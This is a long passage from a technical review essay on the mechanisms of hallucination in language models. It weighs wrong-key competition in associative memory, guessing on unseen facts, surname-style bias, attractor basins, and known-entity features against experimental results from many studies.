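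Nishi and colleagues saw a similar effect in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They used MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can make several edits at once, to write 36 false statements about the order of the months into the model. The farther the false answers were from the true ones, the more the ring of months broke up and the lower the model scored on a general reasoning test.

The researchers do not claim to have proved that the distortion causes the errors, since a large change to the weights could produce both. The test was also unusually severe, with thirty-six contradictions about twelve closely linked months. In Yang and colleagues' sample of 1,000 ordinary facts, the worst single ROME edit raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity only from 69 to 74. However, perplexity measures general text prediction and could easily miss damage to a few neighbouring facts.

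## The view that the fact is intact but the wrong key wins

One fact can outweigh another at retrieval without having corrupted it. For example, a linear memory might store two pairs with keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first with strength 1 and the second with strength 2. The keys are at right angles, so a query that matches one key returns only that key's value. If a question contains both cues, the query is (1, 1), and the memory returns the first value plus twice the second. The second value dominates, although both pairs are intact.

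A model can therefore select the wrong key whenever a question activates more than one, even if the keys don't overlap. Tong and colleagues' question about Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart is an example, since the Warner Bros. label fits both musicians and only the clause about the All-Stars distinguishes them. "Key" means a hidden variable in a probability model until the later discussion of the attention experiments.

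### How hidden keys compete

The probability model comes from Hu and colleagues. A cue in the prompt z points to a key k, the key points to a task t, such as choosing a means of transport, and the task leads to an answer y. Several keys and tasks can be active at once, so the probability of an answer is an average over all of them:

P(y | z) = Σ P(k, t | z) P(y | z, k, t)

Tong and colleagues simplify this by folding the task into the key and considering only two keys, one for the right answer and one for the wrong answer. They assume that each key, once selected, almost always leads to its own answer. This is the sense in which the fact is intact. The odds between the answers then depend only on the odds between the keys, which Bayes' rule splits into two factors:

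P(right) / P(wrong) ∝ [π(k_r) / π(k_w)] × [P(x | k_r) / P(x | k_w)]

Here x is the text of the query, and π(k) is the key's prior strength, meaning how common the key was in pretraining (the initial training on a large body of text). The second factor measures how closely the query is tied to each key. Suppose the Clapton key is three times as common as the Stewart key, but the query fits the Stewart key twice as well. If nothing else matters, the odds are 3 to 2 in favor of Clapton, which gives it 60% of the probability.

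Bayes' rule takes these numbers as given. To connect them with the training text, Tong and colleagues assume that the rest of the prompt favours neither key and that the query's tie to each key reflects how often the two appeared together in pretraining. Under these assumptions, negation could cause errors. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, the question is whether a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" is Albert Einstein or Enrico Fermi. The clause rules out Einstein, but most of its words often appear with his name in training text.

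Hu and colleagues themselves make a stronger assumption, that once a prompt has named two candidates, nothing else in it changes their relative odds. Their main theorem follows almost immediately. It states that the wrong answer wins if its combination of key and task was sufficiently more common in pretraining. Taken literally, the assumption means that a clause determining which candidate is correct would have no effect on a language model's choice, yet the models they tested chose correctly most of the time. They say that the assumption suits candidates that rarely appeared together in training, since the model has had little chance to learn how to choose between them.

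A softer version of the theorem is more believable. If the prompt can multiply or divide the weight of each combination by at most B, the wrong combinations still win when their prior advantage exceeds B². With B = 3, for example, a prompt can at most triple the right combination's weight and cut the wrong one's to a third, so it cannot overcome a prior advantage greater than 9 to 1.

Hu and colleagues distinguish cases where the model selects the wrong key, as in the car-wash question, from cases where it selects the right key but retrieves the wrong task. The distinction is hard to apply. They classify the Einstein question as a task failure but attribute it to a dominant key that links relativity to Einstein.

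### Facts that a model can state but does not use

The theory applies only if the language model has the knowledge it needs. Hu and colleagues tested this with ScientistQA, a set of 2,925 questions about pairs of scientists with similar careers. One question asks whether Einstein or Edward Witten is the theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. In separate conversations, the researchers asked whether each man had received the prize.

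Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to use little reasoning, answered both of these check questions correctly for 76% of the pairs. It still chose the wrong scientist for 19% of those pairs, which accounted for 61% of all its errors. More than half of the errors GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 made at the low setting also came from pairs whose facts they had stated correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro made far fewer errors, but it had also helped write the questions.

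The check questions somewhat overstate what the models knew, because a model guessing at random would answer both yes-or-no questions correctly a quarter of the time. Ignorance is still a poor explanation for most of the errors, since more reasoning cut Claude's overall error rate from 23.9% to 6.2% without access to outside information. *HACK* (2025) likewise identifies hallucinations in which models override established knowledge with high certainty.

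When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight model settings made no errors, so the models could apply the deciding clause when given the facts. But the result doesn't show which step had failed without the profiles, because supplying them removes the need both to recall the facts and to choose among associations.

### Removing a keyword

Tong and colleagues looked for the competition inside individual questions. They used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, and 1,084 ScientistQA questions on which it had passed both checks. For each question they measured a margin, the average log-likelihood per token of the wrong name minus that of the right name. They then neutralised one keyword, such as an award or a university, by replacing its input vectors with the average vector for all tokens, and left the rest of the question unchanged.

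Neutralising a keyword shifted the margin by an average of 0.453 in 454 wrong answers and 0.500 in 612 right ones. A shift of that size changes the relative likelihood of the two names by a factor of about 1.6 per token. Neutralising nearby text of the same length shifted the margin by only 0.037 in wrong answers and by almost nothing in right ones. These figures are the sizes of average signed shifts. Shifts in opposite directions partly cancel in those averages, so individual keywords may have had larger effects.

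To test whether the keywords were associated with particular scientists, the researchers had the model write 20 short continuations about each scientist. For questions the model had answered wrongly, it mentioned a keyword in 41.4% of the continuations about the keyword's "owner" and 7.8% of those about the other scientist. For questions it had answered correctly, the figures were 38.5% and 6.5%.

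This is weaker evidence than it seems for the Warner Bros. case, because both candidates there share the attribute, while the researchers chose keywords that distinguished one scientist's profile from the other's. A model that had merely stored which scientist won which award would also mention the award more often in texts about the winner.

### Changing how often a fact appears

Removing keywords cannot show where their influence came from, so Tong and colleagues created some associations themselves. They invented 50 pairs of people and further trained three models, each with about 3 billion parameters, on 40 sentences about each person, updating only the last four layers. Both people in a pair appeared with the same two institutions, but each appeared more often with a different one. In the most unequal condition, each person appeared with one institution in 28 sentences and with the other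 in only 2.

The test questions included biographies of both candidates. Both biographies mentioned the same institution, so it could not help distinguish the candidates, and other facts determined the answer. The researchers replaced the rival's frequent institution with the right candidate's in both biographies and measured how much the margin changed.

| Model | Difference with equal exposure | Difference with the most unequal exposure | Slope |
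|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.028 | 0.232 | 0.221 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.002 | 0.064 | 0.054 |
| Ministral 3 | 0.013 | 0.564 | 0.531 |

The slope is the fitted change from equal to most unequal exposure. It was positive in all nine runs, three for each model, which is good evidence that the frequency of a pairing can cause a later preference. But the size of the effect varies greatly. The largest difference is a factor of about 1.8 per token in Ministral 3 and only about 1.07 in Llama 3.2. The experiment also measured preferences, not new errors, and training a few layers further may not work like pretraining.

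Tong and colleagues present this as a test of a key's prior strength. But every person appeared in 40 sentences in every condition, so no person became more common overall. The conditions differed in how often a person appeared with an institution, which could equally count as the strength of the link between the query and the key. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the product of the two factors than for the separate effect of either one.

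Fame alone does not explain the ScientistQA errors. Hu and colleagues estimated each scientist's fame from the length, page views and external links of the scientist's Wikipedia page. All eight model settings made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, the opposite of what a simple preference for common names would produce. Claude's error rate at the low setting was 17.4% in those cases and 34.2% in the others. The researchers conclude that the damaging associations connect a person with a particular award, role or institution, although they could not measure how often those pairings appear in the models' training text.

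### Why a strong association does not mark an error

Keywords influenced right answers at least as much as wrong ones. A language model often needs a strong association to answer correctly, and whether the association causes an error depends on which answer it supports and what opposes it.

Tong and colleagues examined this balance by selecting up to six keywords in each of 1,060 questions and neutralising them in every possible combination. They counted two keywords as competing if neutralising each one alone moved the margin by more than 0.10, in opposite directions. Keywords competed in 19.3% of pairs from wrongly answered questions and 13.7% of pairs from correctly answered ones. The difference of 5.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 8.7) is probably real, but competition is also common in correctly answered questions.

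A further experiment tested whether competing keywords change what the model writes. The researchers chose 91 questions that the model had answered wrongly, each with a strongly competing pair of keywords. They neutralised one or both keywords and sampled ten new answers each time.

| Neutralised keyword | Right answers | Right answers after neutralising matched random text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9% | – |
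| Supports the wrong answer | 52.4% | 38.0% |
| Supports the right answer | 15.4% | 32.5% |
| Both | 25.9% | 27.7% |

The opposite effects of the two keywords are the best behavioural evidence for competition, because general damage to the prompt would not raise accuracy in one case and lower it in the other. But the model still gave the wrong name 44.7% of the time after the researchers neutralised the misleading keyword, so one competing keyword is evidently not the whole cause. Many of these errors were also unstable, since the model gave the right name in more than a third of new samples without any intervention.

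Results for Llama 3 8B are similar. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates the model's false answers based on real associations from its other false answers. For the least popular subjects, 1% of responses were false answers based on real associations and 5% were correct. For the most popular subjects, the figures were 14% and 52%. A model therefore has more associations to draw on for popular subjects, which can lead to both correct recall and plausible mistakes. For the same reason, Tong and colleagues' detector measures how a model's preferences reorganise when a keyword is removed, as well as how strong the keyword was.

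### Phrases that bring up the wrong answer

The cue need not be a single keyword. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, trace hallucinations to subsequences, which are sets of tokens that appear in order but not necessarily side by side. They define the association between an input subsequence s and an output o as

Ψ(o, s) = log [P(o appears | s is in the input) / P(o appears)]

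A score of zero means s does not change the probability of o, and a score of log 2 means s doubles it. If the subsequences occur independently, their scores add. A hallucination is then more likely than the faithful answer when its total score is higher, assuming both answers were equally likely beforehand.

In one example, the text describes a successful singer born in New York whose name begins with "El". Elvis Crespo fits this description, but a model may continue with Elton John, who was not born there. Adding that the singer never watched *The Lion King* makes Elton John even more likely, because he wrote songs for the film. As in the Einstein question, a negative statement can strengthen associations with the thing it mentions.

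Sun and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to summarise a paper from its web link. The model instead described *Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization*, a famous paper from the same year. It still described *Adam* when the researchers kept fragments of the link and surrounded them with random text.

To find such phrases automatically, they searched for the parts of a prompt that most reliably reproduced a given hallucination across many altered prompts. They then placed phrases containing half of the original tokens in new surroundings. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the hallucination reappeared 46.5% of the time, compared with 19.8% for phrases chosen by the best competing method. In Olmo 7B, the figures were 42.5% and 27.5%. Because Olmo's training text is public, the researchers also counted how often documents containing the phrase included the false answer. The correlation between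 this frequency and the reappearance rate was 0.72.

That correlation fills part of a gap in Hu and colleagues' evidence, since it relates real hallucinations to real pretraining text. Unlike Tong and colleagues' training experiment, it cannot show that frequency was the cause. Simple addition is also only an approximation, because in Tong and colleagues' tests of every keyword combination, groups of three or more keywords accounted for almost 30% of the interaction effects in wrong answers.

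### Conditions that common knowledge overshadows

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) named a related effect "knowledge overshadowing" in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. It occurs when a dominant condition in a question hides another. For example, when asked for a famous African researcher in machine learning, a model answered Yoshua Bengio, who fits "machine learning" but not "African".

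The same group measured the effect in a second paper, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models from scratch on artificial statements that were all true. Each common statement had a rarer counterpart with mostly the same words but a different answer, much as "Happy New" calls for "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" calls for "Day". They divided the probability of giving the common answer to the rare question by the probability of giving it to the common question. This relative hallucination rate R followed the law

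R = α log(P / P₀)

where P is the ratio of common to rare statements, and α and P₀ are constants. Every doubling of P should therefore add the same amount, whether from 5:1 to 10:1 or from 50:1 to 100:1. Such growth cannot continue forever, and the tests stopped at 100:1. R also rose with the logarithm of model size and with the length of the shared text relative to the distinctive words. When the researchers used these laws to predict hallucination rates in models fine-tuned on ordinary language tasks, the average relative error was 8.0%.

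Prompt length affected GPT-4o's answer to a question about a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box. It gave a 0% chance of finding the cat alive when the question was brief, but 50% when a longer description of the thought experiment surrounded the word "dead".

Overshadowing does not by itself prove that the rarer fact is intact. R measures whether a model has learned the common answer, but not whether it ever learned the rare one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress rare knowledge into more common patterns, which would blur the rare fact itself as well as let the common one override it.

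Their remedy is better evidence that some of the knowledge survives. It finds the overshadowed words, masks them to make a second prompt X′, and scores each possible next token y by

log P(y | X) − log P(y | X′)

where X is the original prompt. If Bengio is almost as likely without the word "African" as with it, the subtraction cancels most of his advantage. On one part of the researchers' own test, this raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 21.6% to 49.5% without further training. The method can only rearrange probabilities that the model already produces, so at least some information about the right answer must have been there.

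### Swapping keys and values in attention

In *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026) worked with attention keys rather than hidden variables. They paired each factual prompt with a counterfactual prompt that had the same length and similar wording but called for a different answer. While a model processed the factual prompt, they replaced its attention keys, its values or both with those from the counterfactual prompt. After the first new token, the model went back to computing its own keys and values.

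Swapping only the values made OLMo 2 give the counterfactual answer in 50% of cases and Qwen 2.5 in up to 90%. Swapping only the keys did not produce counterfactual answers, but it lowered factual accuracy to about 30–40%. Swapping both produced the counterfactual answer every time.

These results support the view that keys and values have different roles, since the values largely determined the content of the answer. They give less support to the view that selecting the wrong key causes ordinary hallucinations. Replacing the values while keeping the keys creates a wrong binding artificially, whereas replacing the keys alone mostly caused forgetting. In the Clapton question, by contrast, every attention key still has its own value, and the supposed problem is that one association gets too much weight.

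The perfect score for swapping both keys and values is also less surprising if the two prompts end with the same token and the swap covers every layer. The final position then receives exactly the information it would have received from the counterfactual prompt, so the model is effectively answering that prompt instead.

### Whether the hidden keys exist in the network

One objection is that "key" is a convenient label for whatever makes the wrong answer likely. The latent-key model does not require a hidden key to correspond to a vector, and a system that added up the evidence for each name, word by word, would also change its answer when a misleading word was removed. Hu and colleagues accept part of this objection, calling their observations "behavioral rather than mechanistic".

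The best reply is that the central claim, that a language model can have the right fact and still follow a stronger association, doesn't depend on finding such a vector. If the claim is right, the model's answers should get better when a misleading cue is neutralised and worse when a helpful one is, and more frequent training on a pairing should strengthen its influence. Tong and colleagues tested all three predictions by intervention and found effects in the predicted directions, which an account that only relabelled errors afterwards could not have predicted.

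A transformer could also implement hidden keys directly. The softmax memory described earlier weights each key by π(k)e^(βq·k). If βq·k equals log P(x | k), apart from a constant shared by all keys, those weights are exactly the probabilities that Bayes' rule assigns to the hidden keys. In a more specific proposal by Sun and colleagues, a phrase has a vector that acts as a key, and a matrix in the last attention layer links that vector to possible answers, much as Kohonen's memory does. They prove that a transformer can represent phrases in this way, but not that trained models do.

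*PRISM* (2026) compares attention maps from working models in cases where prompts contradict what a model has learned. When the model followed its learned knowledge despite explicit evidence in the prompt, its attention spread over general words about the subject and largely missed the words that determined the answer. Wrong-key selection might look like this, but the pattern could be a by-product of the error.

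Tong and colleagues changed the vectors of the input words before any of the model's layers had processed them, so their interventions show which words matter but not where the competition takes place. A direct test would alter an internal vector that supposedly acts as the Clapton key and check whether the model's answer changes to Stewart while it still answers separate questions about both musicians correctly.

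## The view that retrieval is not what fails

A model can give a false answer without retrieving the wrong memory. It may never have stored the fact and have to guess, or it may apply a pattern that holds for most people to someone who is an exception. In either case, separating the keys or changing their strengths would not supply the missing fact.

### Guessing facts that follow no pattern

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that was not trained on this one cannot work it out from other facts, however well its memory is organised.

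The paper's argument turns a language model into a judge of statements. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and its test is an even mix of valid statements from the training distribution and random false ones. Then

error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the test misjudged) − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model generates a false statement. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives the accepted statements and their share of the training distribution. Pretraining tends to make this gap small because rescaling the probabilities to close it would lower the loss.

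The bound follows from the two mistakes the judge can make, which are accepting false statements and rejecting valid ones. The model gives every false statement that the judge accepts a probability above 1/|E|, so if the judge accepts a tenth of all false statements, the model generates those at least 10% of the time. If the valid statements it rejects make up 30% of the training distribution and δ is zero, the model must give 30% of its own probability to statements that the judge rejects. The valid ones among them have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, so nearly all of the 30% goes to false ones.

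For facts such as birthdays, the bound needs only a count. Let s be the number of facts that appear exactly once in N training examples, divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for a birthday. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the guaranteed error rate is about 8% for a million training examples and 18% for a hundred million.

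These errors mainly concern facts that never appeared in the training data, rather than facts that appeared once. Alan Turing devised the count of single appearances to estimate how often a new case will be one that never appeared before. If someone removes a training example at random, the chance that its fact appears nowhere else in the data is s, and a new question has about the same chance of concerning a fact that is absent from the data. A model could therefore recall every stored fact perfectly and still make all the errors that the theorem predicts.

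Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version, without questions or the option of saying "I don't know", in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Innovation* (2026) notes that one form of that bound guarantees nothing once the training text is too large relative to the number of statements it leaves out, although a further assumption removes the problem. Neither version implies that every system must hallucinate. A program that looks up the answers to a fixed list of questions and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as measured by δ.

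### Tests that reward a guess

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to make them admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing instead. If a right answer earns one point and anything else, including "I don't know", earns nothing, a model with even a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average by answering. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

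They propose stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t)

points from giving it, which is positive only if p is greater than t. At a target of 0.9, an error costs nine points, so a model that is 80% sure can expect to lose one point by answering and should abstain. The survey of benchmarks shows that an incentive to guess exists, but not how much hallucination it causes.

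If guessing is the cause, better scoring could reduce false answers without changing the model's memory. Repeated guesses should also vary, as the three birthdays did. Leakage should instead shift answers towards those of similar subjects, and wrong-key selection should favour one rival. Guessing does not easily explain the ScientistQA errors or the extra damage from name-like places in Kaplan and colleagues' study.

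The theorem does not depend on the mechanism. A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, so it makes the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after the same sentence beginning with "He". It must therefore choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time. In associative-memory terms, the two cues have the same key. The general bound covers these errors as well as guesses about unseen birthdays.

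### Patterns that hold for most people

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied false answers that follow a real pattern in the data, such as the link between surnames ending in "-kov" and Russian birthplaces. They invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes, including a birth city, a university and an employer. A person's surname determined each attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the researchers drew it at random. They trained models from scratch on 50 differently worded texts about each of 10,000 people. All the texts were true, so the data contained no wrong bindings.

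When asked about people who did not exist, the models gave the surname's typical answer more often as ρ increased. At ρ = 0.9, that guess would be right for slightly more than 90% of new people from the same population. It still counts as a hallucination because the model has no information about the particular person and presents the guess as fact.

The researchers then tried to detect these guesses. Three of their detectors measured how uncertain the model was about its words, another used attention scores, and the last was a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity. They made invented people for the test by changing the middle names of people in the training data. Some detectors worked well when surnames carried no information, but most failed at ρ = 0.9. The results were similar when they trained an existing model, SmolLM2-1.7B, on synthetic people. The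 detectors also failed when the answer was correlated with the wording of the question, and the AUROC of one uncertainty measure, perplexity, fell sharply from nearly 1.

Training the models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people did not solve the problem. As ρ rose, the models refused fewer questions about unfamiliar people and correctly answered fewer questions about known ones. This happened at every model size, from about 100 million to 1 billion parameters.

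In a closer analysis of a mid-sized model, when the model failed on people it knew, it nearly always refused to answer rather than giving a false attribute. If the surname's usual answer had corrupted the individual facts or outweighed them at retrieval, it should have appeared among the wrong answers. The model seems to have retained the facts that were exceptions to the surname pattern and used the pattern to fill in facts it had never learned.

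This account is still hard to distinguish from leakage, because an associative memory can produce the same guess by adding up overlaps. Suppose 100 stored people share a new person's surname, and each of their keys overlaps with the query by 0.3. If 90 of them come from one city, that city scores 0.3 × 90 = 27, and the memory produces a confident answer. If they all come from different cities, the overlaps are the same but no city scores more than 0.3, so the memory doesn't produce a confident answer.

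Wang and colleagues' mathematical model has much the same structure. It uses kernel regression,

f(x) = k(x, X) k(X, X)⁻¹ Y

where X holds the training inputs, Y their labels, and k measures how similar two inputs are. The inputs act as keys and the labels as values, much as in Kohonen and Ruohonen's least-squares memory. In some regions, 99% of the labels agree. The paper proves that a model of this type that generalises well will make confident predictions there even for inputs it has never seen. If the kernel is so narrow that each example responds only to itself, unseen inputs are easy to detect, but the model cannot generalise. Removing every overlap between keys would likewise remove useful guesses along with harmful ones.

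For existing models, the researchers estimated the strength of an association from how often the things named in a question and the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, models, including GPT-5, gave more confident and consistent answers when associations were stronger. In two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, most detectors were barely better than chance at the highest level of association.

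*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* reports a similar pattern in Llama 3 8B. The researchers blocked attention from the subject's name to the end of the prompt to find out which false answers depended on the name. Answers that changed a lot, such as Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace, were hard to detect, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.69. Answers that barely depended on the name were easier to detect, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.93. After refusal training, the model declined 82% of the questions that had produced answers barely dependent on the name, but only 33% of those that had produced strongly dependent answers.

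A strong association can also override a fact that the model has learned. One of Wang and colleagues' SimpleQA examples asks which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The model answered the Association for Computing Machinery instead of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. By the Wikipedia measure, "computer scientist" is about eight times as strongly associated with the Association as with the Academy, and the researchers think the model very probably saw the right answer in training. If the model answers that she belongs to the Academy when asked directly, the fact is intact and the error is wrong-key selection. Otherwise, the model was guessing from her profession.

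### No basin to settle into

In a Hopfield network, each stable state has a basin of attraction, which is the set of starting states that lead to it. *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory* (Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete, 2026) proposes that a language model's facts form similar basins in the space of its hidden states, the vectors from which it computes the next token. If the prompt contradicts a stored fact, the two pull the state in different directions. If the model has no relevant fact, the state wanders, but the output layer still turns it into a definite answer.

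The researchers taught Qwen 2.5 3B to associate 1,600 made-up identifiers with five-digit codes, using small trainable additions to its weights. With additions to the feed-forward layers and 53 differently worded templates, the model recalled every code but could no longer read a code from the prompt. When the prompt contradicted a stored code, the model produced the stored first digit about 77% of the time. Accuracy then fell to near chance by the fifth digit, although the model's certainty did not fall.

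Leakage and wrong-key selection do not obviously predict this decline. In 96% of the conflicts, the hidden state at the first digit was closest to the basin of the right identifier. The model had apparently retrieved the right fact but failed to reproduce it while generating the answer.

To study hallucination, the researchers averaged the hidden states that several prompts produced for each identifier and treated the average as the centre of that identifier's basin. The distance from a new state to the nearest centre, which they call the margin, was below 32 for recalled codes and above 104 for identifiers the model had never seen. A threshold on the margin could catch every hallucination without rejecting any correct answers, whereas a threshold on output entropy would have rejected 99.5% of them. If leakage or wrong-key selection were responsible for the hallucinations, the state should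 have been close to the basin of a wrong fact.

Some results do not fit the idea that hallucination is the absence of a basin. When the researchers followed the hidden states for 60 unseen identifiers, 31 ended up in the basin of a stored one, and the model was more confident in those cases. This looks more like false recognition, or the retrieval of another identifier's value. Models also answered with codes belonging to other identifiers 17 to 21 times as often as expected by chance. But only about 16% of those codes belonged to the nearest stored identifier, so similarity explains few of them. Liang and colleagues attribute the rest to a bias in the output layer.

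Their test on ordinary facts is weaker than its perfect score suggests. The unmodified model correctly answered 149 of 196 questions about capitals, official languages and continents, and the margin separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 1. But they had built the centres from those 149 correct answers, so each correct answer was close to its own centre almost by construction, and the wrong answers had no centres of their own. When they used centres from the capitals alone, the AUROC for questions about languages was 0.17, far worse than guessing.

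A model can also recall facts without forming basins that this method can measure. After training with a single template, the model recalled the codes almost perfectly in that format, but the margin no longer separated known identifiers from unknown ones. With 1,600 identifiers and additions to the feed-forward layers, the margin's AUROC was 0.43.

The part of the account that concerns the output layer has better support, and it suggests that a confident error does not need a strong competing key. In the Qwen 2.5 family, wrong answers on TriviaQA fell from 82% at 0.5 billion parameters to 32% at 14 billion. Over the same range, the share of wrong answers that the model gave with near certainty rose from 0.3% to 21%. Liang and colleagues describe this share as

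C = exp(−c/Δ)

where Δ is the average gap between the two highest scores when the model is wrong, and c is a constant. Larger models produce larger gaps, so more of their remaining errors look certain.

### A familiar name and a missing fact

According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer questions by default. A well-known name such as Michael Jordan activates "known entity" features, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers can link to a concept. These features inhibit the refusal, so Claude can answer. The unfamiliar name Michael Batkin leaves the refusal in place. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, Claude consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess.

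The same thing can happen naturally when Claude recognises a name but does not know the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous image classification paper that he did not write. Some features for known names were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude refuse to answer.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found similar features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a model's internal vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. They counted a basketball player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features responded almost only to known names and others almost only to unknown ones, across all four types. One unknown-name feature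 responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a film called "20 Angry Men".

Amplifying the strongest unknown-name feature made Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly every question about unknown names, and also a question about a famous basketball player. Amplifying the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, though in one case it made the model invent facts about a non-existent player. The effects were weaker in the larger models. The added vectors were also about twice as long as the residual stream, so the experiments show what these features can do more clearly than how strongly they act in normal use.

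Other models may answer by default. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026). Before a model wrote anything, they took the score of the most likely token that would begin an answer and subtracted the score of the most likely token that would begin an admission of ignorance. The difference was generally lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information about which questions they could not answer. But for 27% of the unanswerable questions, the difference still favoured answering. The parts of the network that promoted answering mostly acted in earlier layers, while those that promoted abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision.

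This does not directly contradict Anthropic's findings. Nguyen and colleagues used questions with no definite answer and passages that lacked the necessary information, whereas the Claude examples depend on whether a name is familiar. In both cases, the error is in the decision to answer.

### Whether false recognition is a mismatch

If a false answer occurs because a familiar name has switched off a refusal, restoring the refusal should prevent it. The model should also fail a separate question about the missing fact. If the fact were intact but another key had matched more strongly, the model would usually answer that question correctly. Leakage would instead require another subject's stored value to have affected the answer.

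False recognition could still be a mismatch between key and value in one sense. Ferrando and colleagues found that the attention heads that extract facts in Gemma 2 attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Amplifying the unknown-name feature at the end of a name reduced this attention, even when the name was well known. The researchers suggest that the feature acts through the attention keys. If so, a familiar name could have a strong key even when the value at the same position lacks the requested fact. The head would then pass on other information from that position, such as the person's field of work, which could be enough for the model to name a plausible paper.

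False recognition is a rival explanation if key-value mismatch is taken narrowly, to mean leakage or wrong-key selection. Karpathy's name is familiar, so the model recognises it correctly. Its error is to treat that familiarity as a sign that the answer is stored, when there may be none for another pair to corrupt or outweigh. Key overlap would be the cause if a model recognised an unfamiliar name because it resembled a known one, but in the "Michael Joordan" example, one extra letter was enough for Gemma 2 to treat the name as unknown.

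## How many false answers are failures of retrieval

Explanations of hallucination differ mainly on whether a model that answers falsely had the right content available. Researchers test this by asking about the same fact in several forms, examining the model's internal activity, and letting it reason before it answers. At most, these tests show that the model holds some information about the answer. They don't identify particular keys or values. Researchers using these tests have attributed from about 13% to almost 90% of errors to failed retrieval.

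### Asking for one fact in several ways

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of another band.

Two tasks test whether a model has stored the fact. In both, the model sees the Wikipedia text that leads up to Paterson's name. It continues the text in one task and answers a question about the missing name in the other. Four more questions, without the text, test whether the model knows the fact. Two ask for the bassist, and two name him and ask for the band. Each model answered every question eight times and passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were right.

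A fact counts as stored if the model passes at least one of the first two tasks, and as known only if it passes all four other questions. A recall failure is a fact that is stored but not known, even when the model can reason before answering.

| Model | Neither stored nor known | Stored, known only with reasoning | Recall failure | Recall failures as a share of all unknown facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
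| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 58% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7% | 3.6% | 28.9% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 13% |

The last column shows recall failures as a share of all the facts that the model did not know even with reasoning. Larger models had stored far more of the facts, so failed recall made up a larger share of those they did not know.

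Failures on rare facts were also mostly failures of retrieval. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones without reasoning but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that models were likely to have stored, so these results don't contradict Kalai and colleagues' argument about birthdays, which concerns facts missing from the training data.

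Their definitions also bias the count toward recall failures, because passing one of two tasks is much easier than passing all four questions. Suppose a model has stored every fact and has an independent 90% chance of passing each question. It would pass all four questions for only about 66% of the facts, and the other 34% would count as recall failures. The table therefore shows how many facts a model failed on at least once, rather than how many of its answers were false.

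Many of the failures also depend on the direction of the question. In the larger models, 40–50% occurred only on questions that ask for the band. The models did much better on these questions when they could choose from four options, and Calderon and colleagues conclude that the reverse association is present but hard to recall. A memory with one-way pairs could produce the same result without storing the reverse association. If Kohonen's matrix stores the band as a key and the bassist as its value, a query with the bassist does not return the band. But when there are four bands to choose from, querying the memory with each one shows which returns Paterson.

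Wording made little difference. None of the 104 comparisons between formal and conversational versions of the questions showed a statistically significant difference. Wording can matter much more when the prompt contradicts what a model has memorised. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that rephrasing the question in such cases can shift the probability of the memorised answer by up to 95 percentage points.

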